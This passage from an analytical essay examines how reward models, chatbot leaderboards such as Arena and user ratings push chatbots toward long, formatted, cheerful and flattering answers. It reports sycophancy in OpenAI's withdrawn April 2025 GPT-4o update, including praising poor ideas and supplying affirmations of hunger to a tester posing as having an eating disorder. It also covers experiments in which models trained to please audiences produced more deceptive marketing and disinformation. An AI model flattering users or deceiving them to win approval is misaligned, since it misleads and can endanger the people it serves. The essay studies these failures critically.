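| Length | One short sentence becomes a long one about aerobic exercise, muscles and stress hormones |
| Structure | The same benefits appear as a numbered list |
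| Jargon | "Healthy blood pressure" becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis" |
| Sycophancy | The answer praises the user's "insightful question" |
| Vagueness | Several broad claims replace one specific explanation |

The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. The researchers also gave the same pairs to four open reward models and to three commercial models acting as judges.

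The isolation was imperfect. In the example for length, the longer answer also recommends at least 30 minutes a day, which some readers would find useful, so a preference for that answer is not purely a preference for padding.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. For lists, they disagreed in only 12.6% of pairs and chose the list version in 89.5%, about as often as people did. This suggests that the preference for lists comes from people, at least when they see both versions. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs and chose the jargon-filled or vague version far more often than people did, so most of that bias seems to come from the reward models.

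Length falls somewhere in between. The models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs and lower in the rest. This differs from the calculation above, in which 60% of judges preferred the long answer for every request. Training against the models' scores would lengthen some answers and shorten others, so it wouldn't necessarily make 98% of answers long.

People chose the flattering version in about half of the pairs, and the reward models did so slightly less often. But the two disagreed on 40.6% of pairs, so they often chose flattery in different pairs. The commercial judge models chose flattery 75–85% of the time, so a developer who replaced human judges with one of these models could make a chatbot more flattering than people's votes would have.

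To find out where the biases came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer was in list form, the judges had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, 54.4% of the time. The slight preference for jargon may arise because knowledgeable answers often use technical terms. The reward models apparently learned to favour the terms themselves, even where people can see that they add nothing.

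On average, the reward models' choices moderately favored the five features (a correlation of +0.36), while people's choices slightly disfavored them (−0.12).

Bharadwaj and colleagues propose a fix that adds training examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses. They took pairs where neither answer had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. They then trained the reward models further on these altered pairs, along with some ordinary Arena votes. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

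Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. For length it fell by only 3.4. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had already favored lists about as much as people did and flattery slightly less, so training against these features moved them further from people's votes. This might still be an improvement for users if people overrate lists or flattery when they vote, but the experiment can't show that, because it judged the models only against people's choices in quick comparisons. It also tested the repaired reward models only on fixed pairs of answers, not by training chatbots with them.

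### How much current models write

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) measured the length of finished models' answers. Its test, YapBench, has 304 requests for which a very short answer is enough. There are 126 factual questions, such as who wrote *1984*, and 118 requests for a single line of code. The other 60 are empty or unclear messages, such as a row of smileys, for which the ideal reply is a brief request for clarification. For each request, the researchers wrote the shortest answer they considered correct, clear and sufficient, then counted how many more characters the model used, excluding formatting symbols and hidden reasoning. A model's overall score is the average of its median excess in each of the three categories.

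Scores differed by more than a factor of ten across the 76 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the most concise, with 23 extra characters. GPT-4 had 51, and GPT-5.2 was ninth most concise with 87. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only the name, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 added Jupiter's diameter and other facts.

This is only weak evidence of escalation. For the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and score was 0.21, below the threshold of about 0.26 for statistical significance with that many models. Models from the same company also aren't really independent. OpenAI also used RLHF on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so preference training doesn't have to make a chatbot wordy.

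The same model can be concise in one situation and wordy in another. GPT-5 was the most concise model on factual questions, with a median of 8.5 extra characters, but did not rank in the top ten overall. Grok 4 Fast added almost no extra characters when asked for a line of code, but about 150 when asked for a fact. A general tendency toward length would not produce such differences, so developers must have trained these habits separately or by accident.

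YapBench also doesn't test whether users mind the extra text. Someone who asks which planet is largest may be glad to learn how big it is. The researchers queried the models directly, without the background instructions that companies add in their own apps, so answers in those apps may be shorter or longer.

*Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared AI agents' answers to legal questions with reference answers by experts, which averaged 536 words. Most models wrote far more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words, and only GPT-5.4-mini, at about 350, was briefer than the experts. Much of the extra text was section headings, background law and explanations of undisputed points. The experts stated the result and the authorities for it directly.

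The models that wrote more tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. GPT-5.5 was an exception, coming second in accuracy with one of the shorter average lengths, about 990 words. *Legal Research Bench* therefore attributes the correlation to general ability rather than to length.

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that average output on benchmark questions has grown about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These figures are weak evidence about padding in chat. On one set of competition mathematics problems in Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 1,436 tokens and scored 22%, while its predecessor from four months earlier averaged 593 tokens and scored 8%, so some of the additional text was probably useful working.

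### Other reasons for long answers

The tests of finished models can't show which stage of training made the answers long. Preference votes are one possibility, but there are others.

Longer answers are often better. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) sorted eleven models' answers to questions about images into five groups by length, comparing each model only with itself. When the models received all the information at once, accuracy rose from 55.8% in the shortest group to 58.9% in the middle one, then fell to 40.8% in the longest. The longest answers may have been less accurate because the questions were harder, not because of their length.

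DatologyAI's results suggest that much of the length is unnecessary, at least for short questions about images. Its 4-billion-parameter model answered 69.1% of questions correctly, using about 30 tokens per answer. Qwen3.5-4B, a reasoning model of the same size, got 70.4% right with 1,284 tokens per answer. DatologyAI sells the data curation behind the shorter answers, and the accuracy gap might be larger on harder tasks.

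Another possibility is that AI judges contribute more to longer answers than people do. In the data that Zhang and colleagues collected, the answers GPT-4 preferred were on average 86 words longer than those it rejected, compared with 32 words for human Arena voters. The two sets contained different answers, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But in the controlled pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, length was also one of the features on which commercial judge models differed most from people. If developers train chatbots on AI judgments, answers could become longer than human voters prefer.

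Newer reward models don't always favour length, though. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how well five of them chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to school mathematics problems. One model, built on the older DeBERTa network, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the wordy one and only 49.5% when it was the concise one. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. The largest gap among them was 81.2% for concise correct solutions against 56.2% for wordy ones. Training a chatbot against that model on such problems would tend to reward shorter answers.

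Other training stages can lengthen answers without any votes. Training on rubric scores produced padding in the experiment described earlier. In *Ministral 3* (2026), the French company Mistral reports adding long examples of step-by-step reasoning to the material that its chat models learned to imitate. The models' test results in science and mathematics improved, but their answers also began to include excessive reflection, internal monologue and backtracking, which Mistral considered unnatural for a general chatbot.

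## Style and competition on public chatbot leaderboards

A company that finds its chatbot too wordy can retrain it, but might hesitate if shorter answers would lower the chatbot's rank on a public leaderboard, where strangers vote on rival models' answers. These leaderboards also provide the largest public record of which styles win votes.

### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request and sees answers from two randomly chosen models. The site names the models only after the visitor votes for one answer, declares a tie or rejects both. Caoui notes in the draft economics paper *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (2025) that the site attracts researchers, engineers and other enthusiasts, whose tastes may differ from those of ordinary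 users. About 21% of the English conversations in Caoui's sample concerned mathematics or coding.

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a single score for each model, rather than one for each answer. The scores use the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%. Models whose scores are too close to separate share a rank.

Arena's founders spun it out as a company in 2025. In June 2026, it reported annualised revenue of $100 million, more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes.

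### Separating style from content

In the summer of 2024, the leaderboard ranked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users considered much better. The researchers who ran the site suspected that style was responsible. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, which estimates how much of a model's win rate comes from features such as length and removes that part from its score.

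The method adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here s_A and s_B are the models' scores. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature of style (length, headings, bold type or lists), and its γ measures how strongly that difference sways voters. One regression estimates all the scores and γs together. If voters tend to choose the longer answer whichever model wrote it, the γ for length accounts for that tendency, so it no longer raises the scores of wordy models.

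LMSYS measures differences in proportion to the answers' size. For length, it uses

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so the same gap counts for more when the answers are short. A 20-token gap gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 20/60, or about 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then puts all four features on a common scale so that their effects can be compared.

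Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, one standard deviation of extra length would raise the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 56%. One standard deviation of extra bold type would raise it to only 50.5%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

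The table shows how the controls changed some models' overall ranks in August 2024:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The leader stayed first, so style alone did not explain its rank. The two small models fell a long way and the Claude models rose. LMSYS also says that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but with both controls its overall rank did not change, and it rose only from fourth to third on difficult requests.

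LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational. Nobody changed the length of an answer to test the effect on votes, and longer answers are sometimes better, as when a model explains its reasoning step by step. The regression may then attribute votes for quality to length, in which case style control penalises models for being thorough. Style control can also correct too little, because any appealing feature that LMSYS didn't measure still counts towards a model's score.

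An independent analysis by Liu (2026) suggests that the first problem is real. Liu used about 98,000 Arena votes to predict winners from 11 features of the answers' style, not their content. Given one random win and one random loss, the prediction ranked the win higher 65.6% of the time. But the weight of word count fell by 76% when the two models had similar overall win rates, so much of the apparent appeal of length may come from stronger models writing more.

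In votes between evenly matched models, style features ranked the win higher 58.5% of the time, compared with 53% for the models' overall win rates and 50% for guessing. That is too small an edge to support Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner in these matches.

### Cheerful answers

In 2025 Arena extended style control to emoji and tone. A Google model labelled the tone of each chatbot's answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

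When Arena controlled for tone and emoji as well as formatting, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell on its leaderboard, while Claude 3.7 rose.

The 64% probably overstates the effect of tone, because it doesn't control for which models wrote the cheerful answers, and some of those models may have been better. Caoui's simplest estimate controls for the model and formatting, and implies that a positive tone would raise a model's chance of winning an even match from 50% to about 54%. The two analyses labelled tone differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

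Cheerfulness also differs from flattery. Liu scored answers for sycophancy and found no significant link between sycophancy and winning. Bharadwaj and colleagues found similar results with controlled pairs, where people chose the flattering version about half the time.

### The leaderboard in 2026

Style control seems to have become the default for ordinary chat by August 2025. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the new web search leaderboard went back to the plain Bradley–Terry formula that month because style affected those votes differently. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control.

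Since May 2026 the rankings have also included votes from people who came to Arena to chat with one model. The site turns 10% of these sessions into comparisons between two random models. Arena found that voters in these sessions favoured the answer on the left, and that models did better if a model from the same maker had written the earlier part of the conversation. It added a term to the formula for each bias, as it does for length.

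In July 2026, Arena added a factuality option, which visitors have to switch on. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), it combines votes with a check of whether the claims in an answer are true. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference and factuality scores, partly because a model that refuses to answer makes no false claims but wins few votes. Even so, a high place in the ordinary ranking is a poor guide to how often a model is right.

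Arena's *Product Changelog* lists two other changes. Since July 2026, a service called AutoEvals has ranked models with reward models trained on Arena votes. Reward models can exaggerate voters' preferences, so these rankings could favour style more than people do. By contrast, a separate leaderboard for agents, which carry out tasks for users, relies less on taste. It started in June and counts events such as file downloads, retries and complaints. In October Arena added an index of unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a job.

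### Votes during ordinary chats

People who visit Arena to compare models may ask test questions they would not otherwise ask. Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, tried to avoid this problem. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built into a chat application, where registered users talk to whichever model they like. The application occasionally offers a comparison, which users can decline before seeing either answer. One answer comes from the model they have been using and the other from another model, with both names hidden. The conversation then continues from the answer they choose, so their choice affects at least the next turn.

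Longer answers tended to win here too. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. The remaining votes include ties, so the shorter answer did not lose all of the other 80%. But 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words, and an answer that much shorter may have left out something the user needed.

Users also tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale suspects that they took the delay as a sign of careful thought, though slower models may also give better answers. After Scale controlled for length, formatting and loading time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale controlled for formatting alone.

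The results suggest that longer responses also have an advantage among people who aren't enthusiasts asking test questions. About 60% of participants made three or fewer comparisons, and only 12.4% of requests were about coding. The participants were still an unusual group, with a median age of 31, and 88.6% had a college degree. Although the conversations were ordinary, the votes were quick comparisons like those on Arena.

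Scale has a commercial interest in this leaderboard because its customers include the kinds of companies it ranks. It promises not to give outsiders the votes behind the rankings, or any similar data it collected in the past 60 days. The policy would therefore allow Scale to sell similar but older votes to a developer, who could use them to train a model for the leaderboard.

### Llama 4 Maverick

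In early April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. A different version of the model had already reached second place on Arena. Goedecke reports that Meta's rank dropped to 32nd when the released version replaced it.

Meta had entered the other version as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Goedecke describes its answers as very long and full of emoji. Caoui's measurements support part of that description. Of the Meta models in the sample, its answers were the longest, most upbeat and easiest to read.

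Within days, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version tested was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers themselves, added the downloadable version to the site and tightened its rules.

The 30-place gap is the most striking evidence of what a company can gain by tuning a model for votes. It doesn't measure the effect of style alone, because the two versions may have differed in other ways. In Caoui's estimates, the experimental version still ranks above the released one after allowing for length, formatting, readability and tone. Its answers may have been better, or they may have had some charm that Caoui didn't measure.

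Record labels in the loudness war sold the loud masters to the public, but Meta entered the crowd-pleasing model on the leaderboard and offered a different one for download. People who downloaded Maverick because of its rank were misled about how it would do in a vote, but they did not get the showy style.

### Private tests and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused Arena of giving large companies an unfair advantage. They examined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model, then published the score of only one. Meta had tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

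Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had entered its own models. They say the project grew out of noticing that Arena showed a Cohere model to voters less often than rival models.

Testing many versions can raise the published score in two ways. The first is luck, because if a company enters several identical models, one will happen to get more favourable votes than the others. Singh and colleagues tried this with two copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. But each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising.

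Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from choosing the best of many versions. They report it as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, which can't both be right. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that such figures depend entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. LMArena puts the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that even this disappears as new votes come in.

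A rough calculation that considers only luck supports Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes in even matches, the standard error of a score is about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high.

The other way to gain is to find a version that voters really like better, and new votes don't remove this advantage. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, although the margins of error overlap slightly. LMArena considers this kind of selection good because it helps companies find their best models. But if voters favour length and cheerfulness, a company that picks the winner of 27 versions will tend to pick a long-winded, cheerful one, even if it doesn't intend to or know why that version won.

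LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. But it promised to label scores as provisional after heavy private testing, and in September 2025 it began marking the scores of anonymously tested models as "preliminary" until they collected enough votes after release. The label accounts for the chance that a score was lucky, but it doesn't show how many versions a company tried. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, had asked Arena to disclose that number along with the versions' scores.

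Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena data helps a model do well there. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena. GPT-4o then judged each copy against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from the site. The researchers also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, to check the models' general ability.

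| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. LMArena replied that the experiment was not evidence about the real leaderboard, because it used an AI judge and a fixed set of questions instead of human voters. That is a fair objection to using the experiment for precise forecasts of leaderboard results, though Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard results correlate very closely with Arena rankings.

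The larger problem for the charge about style is that we don't know what the model learned. It could have picked up a style that the judge liked, or become better at the kinds of questions that Arena visitors ask, which often recur. For example, 7.3% of the December 2024 requests in Cohere's sample reappeared word for word in January. A multiple-choice test can't settle this either, since it doesn't assess how an answer reads.

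### Does a high rank pay?

Companies behave as though rank matters. Google and xAI have cited Arena results when announcing new models, and a company that tests 27 versions in a month clearly cares about its rank. Willison wrote in 2025 that investors were using these scores to judge billions of dollars of investment. That is plausible, but he gave no evidence that any investor had done so.

Willison compared Arena rankings with usage on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. In April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 20th on Arena but was the most used model on OpenRouter, where it processed 1.21 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as GPT-4o mini in third place. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested that OpenRouter's figures could serve as an alternative ranking, since its customers have real work to do and a reason to choose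 carefully.

A poor rank evidently did not stop developers from using Claude. But OpenRouter counts tokens, so a few customers with very large programming jobs can dominate its figures. Developers also know more about models than most people do, and someone choosing a first chatbot might pay more attention to a headline about which model ranks first.

A higher rank can bring a company more data. Arena shows the best models to voters more often, and a company that serves a model through its own system sees every request that Arena sends it. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data. If training on this data improves later scores, as their experiment suggests, a high rank helps a company rank highly again.

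It remains unclear whether companies face a real dilemma or only believe they do, as record labels seem to have believed that loudness sold records. The switch to style control would be a good test, because it changed models' ranks without changing the models. If a higher rank attracts users, a model that dropped several places that day should have lost users to models that rose.

### Are chatbots becoming more alike?

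In a race that nobody can leave, every company's style should move in the direction that voters reward. Caoui's sample covers two periods, and the average answer did change a great deal between them:

| Feature of the average answer | June–August 2024 | April–July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 563 | 995 |
| Passages in bold | 6.2 | 18.0 |
| Headings | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| Bulleted items | 5.0 | 14.5 |
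| Answers with a table | 2% | 10% |
| Answers with emoji | 2% | 15% |
| Answers with a positive tone | 12% | 18% |
| Answers with an assertive tone | 42% | 48% |

Formatting grew faster than length. Answers averaged about 1.1 bold passages per 100 tokens in 2024 and about 1.8 in 2025. These averages also reflect changes in what people asked. For example, requests for practical guidance rose from 10% to 19% of the English conversations, and lists are probably more useful for those requests than for mathematics.

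Caoui also compared individual models, allowing for topic and date, and found that OpenAI's became easier to read while Anthropic's began to use more complex words. Newer models from OpenAI, Google and Meta were increasingly upbeat, but Anthropic's hardly changed. Models from OpenAI and Google also became more assertive, while Anthropic's stayed about the same. Google's and xAI's models wrote the longest answers and Anthropic's the shortest. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini used tables in roughly 30–40% of their answers, and Anthropic's models rarely used them.

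The votes don't explain all of these changes. Some companies' models became more assertive, even though voters liked assertive answers slightly less than neutral ones in Caoui's estimates. Voters liked tentative answers even less, so developers may have made their models more assertive while trying to remove unnecessary hedging.

This looks different from recorded music, where most of the top-ten songs of 2024 were within about one unit of the same loudness. Newer chatbots tended to write more, but Anthropic's differed from the others in tone, vocabulary and use of tables, and Anthropic still had the most used model on OpenRouter. The comparison ends in July 2025, and the companies' chatbots may have become more similar in style since then.

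### The case for counting style

People may have good reasons to vote for a well-presented answer, even though style control can give the impression that such a vote is a mistake. A table can make four phone contracts easy to compare, and a friendly tone can make a frightening diagnosis easier to read about. LMSYS itself accepted that people care about how a model says something as well as what it says. When critics attacked private testing, Arena went further, saying in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing helps companies to optimise for the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing".

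Caoui also treats style as part of what people want from the product. Caoui estimates that the average user's benefit from chatbots rose by 38–54% between July 2024 and July 2025, and attributes 61% of this gain to better capabilities and the rest to better presentation. Capabilities accounted for 71% of the gain in coding, and presentation accounted for 44–47% of the gain in practical guidance.

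These figures come from side-by-side votes, so if people overrate style when they compare answers, Caoui's estimates overstate its importance too. Caoui also counts length as presentation in the main analysis, but warns that longer answers may be more complete. Goedecke's objection also applies here, since choosing between two answers for its own sake differs from trying to get work done. Someone debugging a program will favour the model that fixes it fastest.

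But some attachment to style survives long use. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, many users missed the manner of GPT-4o, which they already knew well, and the company brought the older model back.

A stronger objection to giving voters what they like is that their tastes differ. Caoui assumes that each taste follows a bell curve across users. For length, the average is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 1.10, which implies that about a quarter of users would prefer a shorter answer to a typical request. For emoji, the average is 0.09 and the standard deviation is 1.18, so about 47% would prefer none. Most people in the sample cast only one or two votes, so these estimates of how much tastes vary are fairly indirect. If they are roughly right, adding emoji to please the average voter displeases almost as many people as it pleases.

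### When models compete for an audience

People can judge whether they like headings, but they are less able to judge an answer that pleases them by getting the facts wrong. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win over an audience also makes it less honest.

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: writing sales pitches for products, campaign messages for politicians, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, politician or story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini then simulated 20 people with different personalities, each of whom gave an opinion of both messages and chose one. They trained the model to write messages like the one the majority chose. In a second version of the method, the model also learned to predict the audience's opinions.

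Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or harmful content. The table gives results for the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its original version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and problem | Model | Gain | Problem messages before | Problem messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
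| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Dishonesty increased in five of the six cases, although the models were told to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate as they became more popular. El and Zou also found more populist rhetoric in the campaign messages and more encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts.

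The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The simpler method, which produced the 6.3% increase in sales, raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

Each model in the experiment competed only with other messages of its own, so there was no race between companies in which rivals responded by becoming more persuasive or less honest. The audience was simulated, but El and Zou checked one result with people, who chose the trained Llama's product descriptions over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

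The extra falsehoods can't explain most of that appeal. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, that would account for about a twentieth of the 5.9-point gain with the simulated audience. The model must have become more persuasive mainly in other ways, with misrepresentation rising alongside them.

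## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI had trained the update partly on the approval of real users, whereas El and Zou trained small models to please a simulated audience. The company published two accounts of what went wrong, and reporters later interviewed people who worked there.

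### A weekend in April

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, began rolling out on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday they tried to tone the model down by changing its system prompt, the background instructions a chatbot receives with each conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

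Users complained that ChatGPT praised them without reason. One user jokingly proposed opening a café that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give this example in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and the chatbot provided them. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

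### How the reward changed

OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of rewards for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

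Some made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that flattery lowers an answer's score on the main signal by 1 point and raises its score on the thumbs signal by 2, and that the total reward is a weighted average of the two. Suppose also that 10% of the reference model's answers are flattering and that the penalty weight β is 0.1. The formula from the discussion of length then gives these results:

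| Weight of main signal | Weight of thumbs signal | Effect of flattery on total reward | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.01% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 4% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 94% |

Moving 0.2 of the weight to the thumbs signal leaves flattery rare, but moving another 0.2 makes nearly every answer flattering. Two changes could therefore each pass a separate test and still cause trouble together. OpenAI's actual changes were more varied, and it has published neither the weights it used nor results from retraining the model without the thumbs reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked. This matches OpenAI's published account but doesn't independently confirm it, because both diagnoses come from the company.

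A thumbs up rates a single answer, so the episode counts against the idea that pairwise voting is the whole problem. Pairwise votes still played a part. OpenAI used them as one of its measures when it tested the update on users. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article, reports that they also shaped GPT-4o more generally. It attributes much of the model's popularity to training on these votes, which ChatGPT offered users millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these and other user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Users gave both thumbs ratings and pairwise votes soon after reading an answer.

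### Good results and an uneasy feeling

Before the launch, OpenAI's engineers built many versions of the update and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users get a new version and their results are compared with those for the existing one. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

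Surprisingly, the return rate also favoured the flattering version. If hasty votes were the only problem, measuring whether people came back should have helped to correct for them. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the length of the test, so we can't tell whether the advantage would have lasted a month.

Tests on fixed sets of requests also looked good. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

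According to OpenAI, some expert testers who tried the model by hand felt it was slightly "off" and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries remember a more specific warning. They say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

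This is fairly good evidence of an immediate advantage, but the comparison wasn't controlled, since HH also differed from the existing model in other ways that users may have liked. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose the flattering version of an answer only about half the time, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's results. But their example of flattery praised the user's question, and people may find that less appealing than agreement with their plans.

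The evidence of escalation is stronger, because the model became more flattering than OpenAI wanted, and did so over more than one update. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. These included the March version, which OpenAI restored in April and kept because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

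### A vocal minority?

A delayed harm is harder to find. People complained almost as soon as the update arrived, before anyone could have grown tired of it over weeks of use. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, does resemble the loudness-war criticism, since the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

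Users do see more evidence over a weekend than in a single vote, though. Someone who is told that one idea is brilliant may believe it, but the praise loses its value when the model says the same about the next five ideas, or when other people post screenshots of it calling them geniuses. If so, the praise lost its value because users saw many answers, not because time passed. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on the April update.

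It is also possible that most users didn't mind the update. The A/B testers had liked HH, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the hatred of it to OpenAI's "most vocal users". Many of the famous screenshots came from people trying to provoke a ridiculous answer. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if one in a thousand disliked the update, that would be half a million people, but a test on 10,000 users would have included only about ten of them.

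OpenAI's accounts give no figures for ratings or usage after the launch, so they don't show how many users were unhappy. They say only that by Sunday the model's behaviour clearly wasn't meeting the company's expectations. The unhappy users may well have been a minority, but the testers had sensed a problem before there were any screenshots, so the outcry didn't create it. An average rating can also hide a serious fault. If a model flatters a thousand people about their poems and encourages one to stop taking a medicine, its average rating will still be high.

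### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

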